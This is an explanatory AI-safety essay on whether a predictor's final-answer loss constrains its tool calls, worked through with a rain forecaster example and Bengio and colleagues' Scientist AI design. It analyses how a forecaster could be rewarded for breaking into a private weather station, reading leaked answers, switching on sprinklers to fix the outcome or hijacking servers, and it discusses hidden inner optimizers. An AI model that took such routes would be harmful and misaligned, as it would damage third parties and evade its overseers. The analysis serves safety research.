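# Tool calls that a predictor's final-answer loss does not constrain

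## Predictors, scoring rules and tool calls

A predictor is a system that takes a question and returns a probability for each possible answer. Weather services and insurers run them. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from the AI safety research organisation LawZero, gives a typical example in which a predictor receives the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and returns 0.05. The predictor appears to take no action in this exchange, since it spends no money and sends no messages. Partly for that reason, some AI safety researchers would rather build powerful predictors than powerful agents, which are systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal.

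However, a predictor built on a modern language model can run a program, search a database or query another model before it answers. Its training may still score only the final number. How much of the original safety argument still holds then depends on exactly what that score constrains.

### The right answer and how to score it

A one-off event may not have a "right" probability, but the usual candidate is the posterior, which is the probability of an answer given a prior (what one believed before looking) and the evidence, combined by Bayes' rule. Suppose one in four wells in a district carries bacteria, and a test comes up positive for 90% of the bad wells and 10% of the clean ones. Of 1,000 wells, 250 are bad, and 225 of those test positive; 750 are clean, and 75 of those test positive. So 225 of the 300 positive wells are bad, and a positive test raises the probability from 0.25 to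 0.75. Anyone who starts from the same prior and the same test result must arrive at 0.75, which makes the posterior usable as a training target. A bad prior or thin evidence can still give a posterior far from the facts, and a second test would change it again.

A scoring rule turns a reported probability and an outcome into a penalty. Lower scores are better here, though part of the literature flips the sign. Write q for the reported probability that the well is bad, and y for the outcome, 1 for bad and 0 for clean. The Brier score is (q − y)². The logarithmic score is −ln q if the well turns out bad and −ln(1 − q) if it turns out clean. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the Brier score to Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit McCarthy (1956) with the first clear statement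 of the general condition for such a rule. The public forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

The general condition comes in two strengths. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a better expected penalty than one's true probability. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse, so that reporting the true probability is the only way to get the best expected score. For a well with a positive test, where the true probability is 0.75, the expected penalties come out like this:

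| Reported probability | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Zero-one loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.4375 | 1.112 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0.2100 | 0.612 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.1875 | 0.562 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.2100 | 0.655 | 0.25 |
| 1.00 | 0.2500 | infinite | 0.25 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores both reach their minimum only at 0.75. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives a short proof that the logarithmic score is minimized only by reporting the true probability, for any true probability strictly between 0 and 1. The infinite entry comes from the one well in four that turns out clean after a report of complete certainty.

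Zero-one loss is 1 when the report falls on the wrong side of one half and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) uses it as a prominent example of a rule that is proper but not strictly proper. As the last column shows, every report above one half gets the same loss, so a predictor trained on zero-one loss could report 0.6 to one user and 0.9 to another, for any reason, without changing its expected loss. A strictly proper rule removes this freedom from the final answer, because only reporting the probability the predictor actually holds minimizes its expected loss.

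### One best answer to every question

A trained predictor has to answer many questions, so the result for a single question needs extending. Waghmare and Ziegel state that, under a strictly proper rule, the expected penalty across all questions is lowest only when the answer to each question matches the true conditional distribution for that question, except possibly on a set of questions with zero probability of coming up.

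In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) require a version of this property in Scientist AI, their design for a predictor without goals. The training objective must equal zero when every answer matches the posterior and exceed zero otherwise.

Predictors are attractive for safety because one that has minimized its loss seems to have no room to pursue a goal of its own. An agent pursues a goal by choosing among options, and if every question has a single best answer, a predictor that has reached it has no options left. To steer a reader, it would have to alter some number, which would raise its loss. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) gives statisticians' simpler version of this idea as "honesty is the best policy".

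The claim holds at the minimum of the loss, but real training stops short of it. The claim also covers only the filled-in table, not how a network fills it in, so two networks could produce identical answers through quite different internal computations.

### Tool calls are not in the table

A tool call is any step before the answer that uses something outside the predictor's own computation, such as running code, querying a database, searching, or calling another model. The trace is the full sequence of tool calls and results that precedes an answer. A final-answer loss is a training loss computed only from the reported probability and either the recorded outcome or a target probability, so the trace is not an input to it.

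In the well example, one predictor looks up the test result in the district's registry, finds it positive and reports 0.75. Another looks up the same result, emails a local newspaper about the well, and then reports 0.75. Any final-answer loss gives both the same penalty, however the well turns out. This is consistent with the theorem, which covers the map from questions to probabilities and not actions such as sending the email.

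Calls affect the loss indirectly, through what they return. The best report is the posterior given the evidence the predictor has, and a predictor that can fetch evidence partly determines what that evidence is. The best report was 0.25 before the registry lookup and is 0.75 after it. So some calls lower the expected loss because of the information they provide, whatever else they do in the world, and the loss does not constrain others at all.

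Whether a tool call helps also depends on the target. If the loss compares the report with a recorded outcome, new evidence about that outcome helps lower the loss. If the target is the posterior on a fixed dataset, as it is for Bengio and colleagues, a call can help with the calculation, but evidence from outside the dataset may move the report away from the target.

### What a call can touch

Since the loss does not distinguish the lookup from the email, tool calls need to be classified another way. The natural way is by their side effects, which are the changes a call makes in the world apart from the result it returns. This gives roughly four kinds of tool calls.

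Pure computation is the mildest kind of tool call. For example, the predictor might run a ten-line script to work out the 0.75, or simulate 10,000 wells and count the outcomes. Such a call uses time and electricity but changes nothing else, provided the code's environment is actually closed.

Reading stored data, whether from the registry, a rainfall archive or a web search, is mostly harmless. But a search query goes to someone else's server, where it may stay in the logs and where anyone with access can read its text. The result can also cause problems, for instance if the archive contains the outcome that the trainers use for scoring.

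The effects of calling another model are harder to bound, because the call can affect anything the second model can affect. A query to a model with no tools is close to pure computation, but the same query to a model with an email account might not be, particularly if it is an instruction rather than a question.

A tool call writes to the outside world when it sends an email, edits a registry, orders a new test or opens a valve. Making that change is the call's ordinary function, and the returned result may be only a confirmation.

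These four categories describe how far a call's effects reach, not types of software. A code runner with a network connection can make all four kinds of call, and a web request that appears only to read a page can place an order if the site treats it as one. A developer can't tell much from a tool's name and has to check what the tool is connected to in order to know which kinds of call it permits.

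### Scoring the answer and scoring the process

Developers can add process scoring to a final-answer loss, which means rewarding or penalizing steps of the trace as well as the answer. For example, they can apply a small penalty for each tool call, have a human reviewer grade each step, or heavily penalize sending any email.

Extra terms of this sort do not make the report less honest if they depend only on the trace. By the time the predictor reports a number, the calls are over and the extra term is a constant. Adding a constant to a strictly proper rule does not change which report minimizes it, so after a positive test, 0.75 is still the only best report. For the same reason, Waghmare and Ziegel treat scoring rules as equivalent when they differ only by a term that does not involve the report.

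The penalty does change which trace scores best, which can reduce accuracy. If the penalty for a registry lookup exceeds the expected improvement in score from the information, the predictor scores best by skipping the lookup and reporting 0.25, an honest answer based on poorer evidence. Process scoring also requires a person or program that can tell good steps from bad ones, whereas a final-answer loss requires only the report and the outcome or target.

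### A hidden agent that answers correctly

LawZero raises the case of a predictor that is accurate but still has hidden goals. For example, someone who plays for Brazil in the World Cup can forecast accurately by predicting that Brazil will lose and then throwing the match. If the forecast was confident, it would earn an excellent score under either the Brier or the logarithmic rule, because both rules score only the forecast and not the harm the player did by throwing the match.

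Suppose training accidentally produced a network containing something like an agent (an "inner optimizer" in the literature), but the network still answers every question with the posterior. If it can output only numbers, its goals don't affect what it outputs. It gives the same answers as an honest predictor, and it would have to misreport to accomplish anything else. Bengio and colleagues argue that the serious harms they have in mind would take either many misreports coordinated across many questions or very large ones, and that such patterns are rare among predictors at any given level of loss. They concede that nobody has yet formally established this rarity for specific scenarios. The argument still has some basis, because every misreport departs from the single best set of answers.

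With an email account, the same network can correctly report 0.75 and also send the message. An argument that coordinated wrong numbers are rare does not apply here, because the reported number is right. A single call might do what would otherwise have taken a long run of misreports.

None of this makes a hidden agent more likely to arise. A loss that does not depend on a call does not train the predictor to make it, and a predictor without goals might never use the call in a strange way. But if a predictor does have a goal, acting on it increases the loss when the predictor can only report numbers, and may not when it can also send mail. Bengio and colleagues' design avoids this problem, at least as described, because the predictor returns only probabilities and a scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the predictor, calls the tools.

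## A worked example: a rain forecaster with five tools

A weather office wants the probability that the rain gauge at its airfield will record rain tomorrow. At this time of year it rains there on 30% of days, so a forecaster with no other information should report 0.3. The office reads the gauge the following night and trains the forecaster on the logarithmic score of its report.

The forecaster can call five tools before it answers. A public feed returns "rain" or "dry" for the next day and is right 90% of the time on both rainy and dry days. A private weather station on a neighbouring farm requires a password the owner never gave the forecaster. An archive holds the gauge readings the office has filed. A network switch turns on the sprinklers beside the gauge. A code interpreter runs any program the forecaster writes.

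### The best report for a given trace

Write x for the question and Y for the outcome, 1 if the gauge records rain and 0 if it does not. The forecaster's policy is its rule for choosing the next call from the question and the results so far. Following the policy produces a trace t with probability P(t | x). The forecaster then reports q, and the office scores it with S(q, Y). The expected loss is

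Σₜ P(t | x) · E[S(q, Y) | x, t]

which is the expected score after each trace, averaged over the traces the policy might produce.

The report q appears only in the expectation on the right. If S is strictly proper, the only report that minimizes that expectation for a given trace is P(Y = 1 | x, t), the probability of rain given the question and the trace.

As in the well example, the best report is unique only for a given set of evidence. It is 0.3 with no calls, 0.794 after the feed returns "rain" and 0.045 after it returns "dry".

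To compare traces, substitute the best report back into the formula. Let G(p) be the lowest expected score anyone can get when the true probability is p. Under the logarithmic score, G(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the entropy of the outcome, a measure of how uncertain it is. Natural logarithms give entropy in units called nats. Under the Brier score, G(p) = p(1 − p). The expected loss of a policy that always reports honestly is then

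Σₜ P(t | x) · G(P(Y = 1 | x, t))

or, under the logarithmic score, the entropy that remains on average once the trace is in. The report has dropped out, and the calls are all that is left to choose.

### What the public feed is worth

With no calls, the expected logarithmic loss is the entropy at 0.3, which is 0.3 × 1.204 + 0.7 × 0.357 = 0.611 nats. The expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.210.

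Now suppose the forecaster reads the feed. The feed returns "rain" on 34% of days, correctly on 27% of all days (0.3 × 0.9) and wrongly on 7% (0.7 × 0.1). The probability of rain after a "rain" reading is 0.27 / 0.34 = 0.794. The feed returns "dry" on the other 66% of days, and it rains on 3% of all days despite a "dry" reading, so the probability of rain after a "dry" reading is 0.03 / 0.66 = 0.045. The entropies at those two probabilities are 0.508 and 0.185 nats. Weighting them by 0.34 and 0.66 gives an expected loss of 0.295 nats. Replacing each entropy with p(1 − p) in the same weighted sum gives a Brier score of 0.084.

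The value of a call is the amount by which it lowers the expected final-answer loss, so the feed is worth 0.611 − 0.295 = 0.316 nats. DeGroot (1962), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Sequential Experiments*, likewise defined the information in an experiment as the expected reduction in uncertainty. He noted that when someone has to act on the result, their losses would presumably determine how to measure uncertainty. For a forecaster under the logarithmic score, that measure is entropy, and the expected reduction is the mutual information between the call's result and the outcome.

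Reading the feed lowers the forecaster's average loss but raises its loss on the one day in ten when the feed is wrong. If the feed returns "dry" and it rains, the forecaster has reported a 0.045 chance of rain and its loss is 3.09 nats. Without the feed it would have reported 0.3, for a loss of 1.20. If the feed returns "rain" and the day stays dry, the loss is 1.58 nats instead of 0.36.

### Evidence that costs nothing

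The feed helps on average for a reason that isn't specific to these numbers. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a general proof that a rational agent never expects to do worse by looking at free evidence before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

*Don't Look Now*, by the philosophers Ahmed and Salow, gives the short proof in full. A forecaster who has read the feed could still ignore it and report 0.3 every day, for an expected loss of 0.611. Choosing the best report for each reading therefore cannot do worse than choosing one report for both. The paper compares this to a government that may set a different tax regime in each US state. The government can always pick the same regime everywhere, so the freedom to vary cannot leave it worse off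 by its own measure.

For most decisions, the gain from new information can easily be zero. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella gains nothing from a reading that would leave them carrying it either way. But a forecaster scored by a strictly proper rule can report any value between 0 and 1, and every shift in its probability changes the best report, so any call whose result might move that probability has positive value. Such a loss gives a forecaster more reason to collect information than almost any practical decision gives a person.

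Two conditions on the proof matter here. The first is that looking must be free, which Ahmed and Salow take to exclude anything the agent itself counts as a cost, including money and time. A final-answer loss makes every call free in this sense. Breaking into the farm's weather station harms someone, but the office computes the score without counting that harm, so training penalizes the break-in no more than it penalizes reading the public feed.

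The other condition is that using a tool must not affect the event being predicted. The feed meets this condition because reading a forecast doesn't change the weather. The theorem doesn't apply to the sprinklers, which fail the condition.

Ahmed and Salow also argue that the theorem can fail when an observation is inexact. Their example is an unmarked clock with one hand and 60 possible positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so the evidence favours "even" when the truth is odd. At every even position, the evidence likewise favours "odd". Someone offered bets on odd and even would do better not to look. This happens because the observer cannot tell exactly which evidence they have received. If they could, they would know the hand was at 53, since only that position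 produces that evidence. This objection seems to have little force against software tools. The feed returns one of two words and the trace contains that word exactly, so a forecaster that conditions on the trace uses exactly the evidence it received.

### The other four tools

The private station's value depends on where its data come from. If the station only relays the public feed, a forecaster that breaks in and reads "rain" learns nothing it couldn't have learned from the feed, and its expected loss is again 0.295. Reading both sources doesn't reduce the expected loss any further.

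Suppose instead that the station has its own sensors, with the same 90% accuracy and with errors unrelated to the feed's. Both sources return "rain" on 25% of days, and the probability of rain is then 0.972. Both return "dry" on 57% of days, and the probability is then 0.005. On the remaining 18% they disagree, the two readings cancel, and the probability returns to 0.3. Weighting the entropy in each case by its frequency gives an expected loss of 0.161 nats. For a forecaster that has already read the feed, the break-in now reduces expected loss by 0.134 nats. This is less than half the reduction from the feed, because the second reading often repeats the first.

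If the archive already contains the outcome that the office will use for scoring, the forecaster can look it up, report 0 or 1, and incur zero loss. A tool result that reveals the recorded answer is called an answer leak. This one is worth the full 0.611 nats, the most that any call can be worth on this question.

Running the sprinklers over the gauge also brings the loss to zero, because the gauge then records rain regardless of the weather and the forecaster reports 1. The formula for mutual information does not account for this drop of 0.611 nats. The call makes the outcome certain before any result comes back, so no result can carry information about it, and the mutual information is zero. The loss falls because the call changed the outcome, whereas the other calls only revealed something about it. Human forecasters paid for accuracy can be in the same position if they can influence the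 event.

The code interpreter helps the forecaster calculate the right probability from its evidence but adds no evidence about the weather. Suppose that without it the forecaster makes a common mistake and uses the feed's accuracy directly, reporting 0.9 after "rain" and 0.1 after "dry" and ignoring that rain was the less likely outcome to begin with. Its loss is 0.105 nats nine times in ten and 2.303 nats one time in ten, for an expected loss of 0.325 nats. A three-line program that applies Bayes' rule reduces the expected loss to 0.295 nats. The interpreter therefore lowers this forecaster's expected loss by 0.030 nats, but it would not help a forecaster that already does the calculation correctly.

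| Calls made before the report | Logarithmic loss (nats) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.611 | 0.210 |
| Public feed, with the arithmetic mistake | 0.325 | 0.090 |
| Public feed, arithmetic correct | 0.295 | 0.084 |
| Private station that relays the feed | 0.295 | 0.084 |
| Public feed and a station with its own sensors | 0.161 | 0.048 |
| Archive that holds the outcome | 0 | 0 |
| Sprinklers over the gauge | 0 | 0 |

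The values in the table do not track harm. Reading a file and falsifying a measurement both have a value of zero, and reading the public feed, which anyone may do, has the same value as a break-in.

### Three classes of call

The calls fall into three classes according to what they do to the expected loss.

Some calls are idle, meaning that they affect nothing the office scores and so leave the expected loss unchanged. For example, the forecaster can read the feed a second time, email a newspaper, or break into the relaying station after it has already read the feed. Ahmed and Salow make the corresponding point about Good's theorem, that it is still permissible to look at free evidence that has no bearing on the decision.

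Other calls are interchangeable. To lower its loss from 0.611 to 0.295, the forecaster needs the feed's reading, which it can get equally well from the feed or the relaying station. The loss pushes the forecaster to make one of the two calls but doesn't determine which. The choice depends on whatever else has shaped the policy, such as habits from earlier training or the order in which the forecaster tried the tools.

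A call is free if the forecaster can add it, drop it or swap it for another without changing the expected final-answer loss. The forecaster can add or drop idle calls in this way, and can swap interchangeable calls for each other.

The remaining class consists of rewarded calls, which lower the expected loss and have no equally good substitute. The station with its own sensors, the archive and the sprinklers belong here, as does the public feed if it is the only source. The training signal favours making these calls whatever their side effects, unless the developers add a penalty for them. For example, a break-in that lowers the expected loss by 0.134 nats would lower it by the same amount if it also wiped the farmer's records.

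A call's class can change. Breaking into the relaying station is interchangeable before the forecaster reads the feed and idle afterwards. If the feed is down for maintenance, the break-in becomes the only way to get the reading and is worth 0.316 nats. This makes it hard to sort tools into safe and unsafe ones by incentive, because the incentive to use a tool depends on what else is available at the time.

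Ties can also depend on the scoring rule. Feldman's *Some Properties of Bayesian Orderings of Experiments* ranks experiments by the uncertainty they are expected to leave, relative to a chosen measure of uncertainty. An alarm that never sounds before a dry day and sounds before 67.7% of rainy ones has an expected logarithmic loss of 0.2949, the same as the feed's to four decimal places. Its Brier score is 0.0851 against the feed's 0.0842, so the feed does slightly better under that rule. The relaying station returns the same word as the feed every time, so the two tie under any scoring rule, and changing the rule would not make a forecaster prefer the feed to the break-in.

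### When the outcome is already on file

Most training questions have to be about the past, because waiting for future outcomes would take too long. The office might ask about a Tuesday last spring, hide the gauge reading, and score the forecaster against it. Using past questions changes the incentives for two of the tools in opposite directions.

Running the sprinklers today cannot change what the gauge recorded last spring, so they become an idle call. The forecaster could still switch them on without affecting its score, but training no longer encourages it to.

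Searching the archive can now improve the forecast, because the archive may hold the answer to a question about last spring. For a question about tomorrow, it holds only old readings, which confirm the 0.3 that the forecaster already had. Asking about the past prevents the forecaster from interfering with the outcome, but it also means the answer could leak through the archive.

| Call | Outcome still to come | Outcome already on file |
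|---|---|---|
| Email to a newspaper | Idle | Idle |
| Feed, or station that relays it | Interchangeable | Interchangeable |
| Station with its own sensors, after the feed | Rewarded (0.134) | Rewarded (0.134) |
| Archive | Idle | Rewarded (0.611) |
| Sprinklers | Rewarded (0.611) | Idle |
| Interpreter, if the arithmetic is wrong | Rewarded (0.030) | Rewarded (0.030) |

The right-hand column assumes that the feed and the station store their old readings and that the forecaster cannot write to the archive. If it can, it might replace the entry for last spring before the office reads it, report an answer that matches the new entry, and incur no loss, so using a record with an early date helps only if the forecaster cannot alter that record.

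In both columns, the forecaster is still rewarded for breaking into a weather station that has its own sensors. The break-in gives it information about the outcome, which lowers the loss just as well when the outcome is last spring's weather as when it is tomorrow's.

### The same sorting as a causal diagram

The classes so far come from arithmetic. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) shows how to do part of the sorting from a diagram, without numbers. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with a node for each relevant variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. One node is a decision and at least one is a utility, the quantity the system is trained to increase. Here the utility is the negative of the score, so higher is better.

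Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and gets utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. The system could therefore increase its utility by shifting those opinions, for instance with posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. Informally, a system has this incentive for a variable if being able to choose its effect on that variable separately from all its other effects would matter to its utility.

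They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable if and only if a directed path runs from the decision, through that variable, to the utility. Without such a path, the decision cannot increase the utility by changing the variable.

To draw the rain forecaster, take the choice of calls as the decision and assume that the forecaster always reports the correct posterior afterwards. (The theorem covers one decision at a time, and fixing the later decisions in advance is a standard way to meet that restriction.) For the public feed, the path is

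call → reading → report → score

and the weather has its own arrows to the reading and to the gauge record, which also feeds into the score. An email to a newspaper adds an arrow from the call to the newspaper's coverage, and nothing leads from there to the score. No path, so no incentive. Everitt and colleagues are explicit that their definition leaves out side effects of this kind, even if every optimal policy happens to cause them.

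The sprinklers add a second path:

call → gauge record → score

Now the diagram allows an incentive to control the gauge record. If the question is about last spring, the first arrow and the incentive both disappear, because a call made today cannot affect a reading made then. Everitt and colleagues propose a similar redesign for the recommender. They would reward it for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original preferences, so changing the user's opinions would no longer affect the reward.

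The break-in is more complicated, because it lies on a path:

call → unauthorised access → reading → report → score

In the diagram, the intrusion is a means of getting the reading rather than a side effect. Whether there is an incentive to intrude depends on whether the station has its own sensors. If it does, every optimal policy uses the access, so there is an incentive. If the station only relays the feed, a forecaster can do equally well by leaving it alone, so there is no incentive under Everitt and colleagues' definition, which requires the difference to appear under all optimal policies. A path is therefore necessary for an incentive but not sufficient, since an interchangeable call can be on a path without there being an incentive to make it.

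They say a variable has value of information if letting the system observe it before deciding would raise the best utility the system can get. They apply this definition only to variables that the decision does not affect, which is close to the condition in Good's theorem that looking must not affect the event. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), an older paper in the same line of work, describes a mixed case, in which intervening on a variable is useful because it gives better information. For example, the forecaster might be able to send a repair crew to the farm's faulty sensor. That call would change the world, but it would help the forecaster by improving the sensor's reading, not by changing the gauge record.

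Whoever draws a diagram has to know the causal relationships already, and a missing arrow makes a dangerous tool look harmless. For example, a developer who does not know that the sprinklers reach the gauge will not draw that path. Everitt and colleagues also point out that their results cannot be used to compare the strengths of different incentives. That comparison requires figures like the 0.134 and 0.611 above.

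### Computation as a resource

The interpreter improved the forecast by 0.030 nats by correcting one simple mistake the forecaster made. On harder problems, the forecaster may never finish the calculation, and more computation keeps helping.

*Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) distinguishes information that arrives from outside, the kind statisticians usually have in mind, from information that comes from thinking, which a reasoner's evidence already implied. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the standard theory of when to think more, which they called rational metareasoning in 1991. In this theory, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the eventual decision, minus the value of the time and other resources it uses. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) states the resulting rule that a reasoner should stop and act once no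 computation has positive value.

That rule works only if computation is penalized. Suppose the forecaster does not know Bayes' rule and instead simulates n days on which the feed returns "rain", then reports the fraction that turned out wet. The sampling error adds 0.1635/n to its expected Brier score on such days, which is 0.0016 with 100 simulated days and 0.000016 with 10,000. This error never reaches zero, so one more simulated day always helps. If each simulated day adds a penalty of one ten-millionth of a point, the sum of error and penalty is lowest at about 1,280 days, so the forecaster should stop there. A final-answer loss has no such penalty, so it gives no stopping point unless an exact method exists. One exists here, because the exact probability is 0.27/0.34.

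The theory also assumes that computations have no external effects, but tool calls can have them. *Learning to select computations* (2017) follows a formal version by Nicholas Hay and colleagues from 2012, in which a reasoner's possible actions are computations, and each one only updates its beliefs and incurs a penalty. The assumption is reasonable for arithmetic inside a sealed program, but it fails for a forecaster that can rent servers, or take over someone else's, to run a bigger weather model.

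### Bostrom's Riemann hypothesis example

The extreme version of this worry is a well-known AI safety scenario called the *riemann hypothesis catastrophe*. Somebody asks an AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and the AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. The idea may go back to Marvin Minsky, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it in *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists it under "infrastructure profusion", where a system pursuing some goal diverts most resources into infrastructure at humanity's expense.

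The example is relevant to final-answer losses because the task looks harmless. The answer is yes or no and is already a mathematical fact, so the system has no outcome to tamper with. Its uncertainty is entirely computational, so observing the weather or anything else wouldn't help much, and the only valuable resource is more computation. In the terms used above, acquiring hardware is therefore a rewarded call.

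Finite goals do not obviously avoid the problem. The guide describes an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can always do a little better by checking the count again. Similarly, a forecaster at 0.999 can still expect to gain about 0.008 nats under the logarithmic score by becoming certain.

The example assumes both that more computing lowers the loss and that the forecaster is an agent that has a goal and works out how to achieve it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that agents with many different final goals would pursue similar intermediate ones, but his argument relies on their being skilled at planning and means-ends reasoning. Training on a final-answer loss favours traces that scored well, which does not by itself produce such a planner. A forecaster could learn to seize hardware because similar actions improved its scores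 in training, or because training produced a general ability to plan that it then applied to a new situation. The loss does not rule out either route or show that either is likely.

The example also assumes that the system values an answer that arrives years later, after it has converted the solar system into hardware, and that its tools let it start building. According to the reading-group guide, short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should both make large investments in infrastructure less worthwhile. An office that wants its forecast by six in the evening, for example, gives the forecaster no credit for one that arrives years later.

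With those assumptions removed, a smaller problem remains. A forecaster that needs an hour of server time to run a better weather model lowers its loss by getting that hour. It can rent the server from a cloud provider or run the model on a hijacked machine, and its expected loss is the same either way if the output is the same.

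## The Scientist AI Predictor and its conditions on tool use

A final-answer loss does not push a forecaster to rent a server rather than hijack one. In Scientist AI, the scaffold calls the tools, so this choice is never left to the forecasting component, called the Predictor. A short appendix to the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues sets conditions on those calls. How much the conditions achieve depends on what the rest of the design guarantees.

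### One number for every query

The Predictor takes a statement y and a context x, written in natural language, mathematics or code, and returns the probability that y is true given x. It is stateless, meaning its answer depends only on the current query. Mathematically, the Predictor is a table with one probability for each query, although in practice a neural network computes each entry on request.

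The training data separate facts from claims. If the Flat Earth Society states that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s², the dataset records only that the society made this statement in 2025. Whether the Earth does so is a separate hypothesis, whose probability the Predictor must estimate. The dataset treats only direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements as facts. Bengio and colleagues want the Predictor to explain human writing rather than imitate it, because a model that imitates people may also pick up their goals.

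The correct entry for each query is its posterior given this fixed dataset and a broad prior over causal models of the world. The training objective, J, reaches its minimum of zero only at the table of posteriors. Since J depends only on the numbers in the table, it is a final-answer loss.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the design, notes an exception. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the context is impossible, the ratio is zero over zero, so any answer satisfies the objective. A hidden agent could use that freedom to influence readers. The paper proposes rejecting queries whose context is contradictory or extremely improbable. It treats this freedom as a vulnerability even though it arises only for odd questions. Unconstrained tool calls would give a system a similar freedom on ordinary ones.

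### Training that ignores consequences

In consequence-invariant training, no training signal depends on the effects of the predictor's released answers. Bengio and colleagues state this requirement both informally and formally. Informally, nothing in training may reward a Predictor for the real, predicted or desired effects of deploying its answers. This applies to the objective, the update rule and the choice among saved versions of the network. For example, developers could not keep the version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release, because a version can score well by making its own forecasts come true.

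The Predictor can still learn to forecast consequences. For example, training may penalize it for giving the wrong probability that a published forecast will start a bank run, but not for causing the bank run.

The formal definition uses relabellings of future events that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling, it treats a Predictor and its relabelled counterpart in the same way. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior is symmetric under these relabellings, so the training target doesn't favour either of two futures that such a relabelling swaps.

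Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where the released forecast affects the movement. If the forecast probability of a step up is between 1/4 and 3/4, it becomes the true probability. A Predictor could therefore push the number towards 10 by forecasting 3/4 whenever it is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above, and every forecast would be accurate. The symmetry rules this out, because any pull towards 10 on one side of zero requires an equal pull towards −10 on the other. They acknowledge that the symmetry does not rule out a pull towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

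When several forecasts would each come true if released, the scaffold chooses among them. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for this choice and for every other selection the scaffold makes outside the Predictor. Acceptable criteria include J, calibration on the training data, fixed test suites and the Predictor's own estimates of harm. Tool calls are also selected outside the Predictor, so the same requirement applies.

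### Intermediate statements

The Predictor can answer directly or with help from a second trained model, the Explainer, which proposes statements that might bear on the query. Suppose the query is whether the airfield gauge will record rain tomorrow, and the Explainer proposes "A front will arrive by noon". If the Predictor gives the front a probability of 0.4, and gives rain 0.6 with the front and 0.1 without it, the probability of rain is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. In practice, the system samples several sets of statements and averages the results. For a mathematical conjecture, the Explainer might propose a proof sketch.

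These steps come before the answer, as tool calls do, but J constrains them. Each proposed statement is also a query, so a wrong probability for the front is a wrong entry in the table. Bengio and colleagues therefore argue that an explanation that looks plausible at every step but reaches a harmful conclusion would raise the loss. They concede that the network might encode beliefs that it cannot express in words, which this check would miss.

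### The guardrail and the safety bound

Before releasing a number, the scaffold runs a guardrail check. It queries the Predictor for the probability p of a harmful event H, which the designers choose, both if it releases the number and if it does not. If release would raise the log-odds of H, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a threshold α or more, the scaffold returns "noprediction" instead.

In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that releasing the 55% estimate causes harm. LawZero gives no probability of harm without release. If it were 1%, release would raise the log-odds of harm from −4.60 to −0.85, an increase of 3.75, and the scaffold would withhold the answer at any reasonable threshold.

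Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if, over a whole deployment behind the guardrail, its released answers raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit compared with releasing nothing. Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

When randomly initialized Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that fraction within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band, and training could multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the chance of ending up with a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

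Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is small because coordinated errors are rare. Suppose the Predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and seriously harming 100 users would take 100 wrong safety judgments per user. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they offer the figure only to give a sense of scale. They argue that C_bad is small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that points towards the dangerous Predictors.

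The proof takes a few lines, and most of the safety case depends on these two arguments. Nobody can compute either factor directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest searching narrow loss bands for dangerous Predictors, which could show that a claimed R_shell is too small but could not certify that it is large enough. They must also assume separately that the true posterior is safe behind the guardrail, since many individually acceptable releases might together be unacceptable.

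### What the appendix asks of a tool call

The appendix on tools addresses the worry that competitive AI systems have to run experiments, search and adapt as they go. The loops that do this look agentic, and a system without them might be less competitive. Bengio and colleagues reply that the component that acts, here the scaffold, can be separate from the one that stays honest.

The Scientist AI Predictor may make a tool call only if the call reduces its approximation error on the current query. The result must enter the Predictor solely as conditioning information, as part of the context x. The call must not train the Predictor to "steer the world through its calls". Any imported document first goes through the process that separates facts from claims. If a learned component selects the calls, it should count only an improvement in J as success, not any downstream effect.

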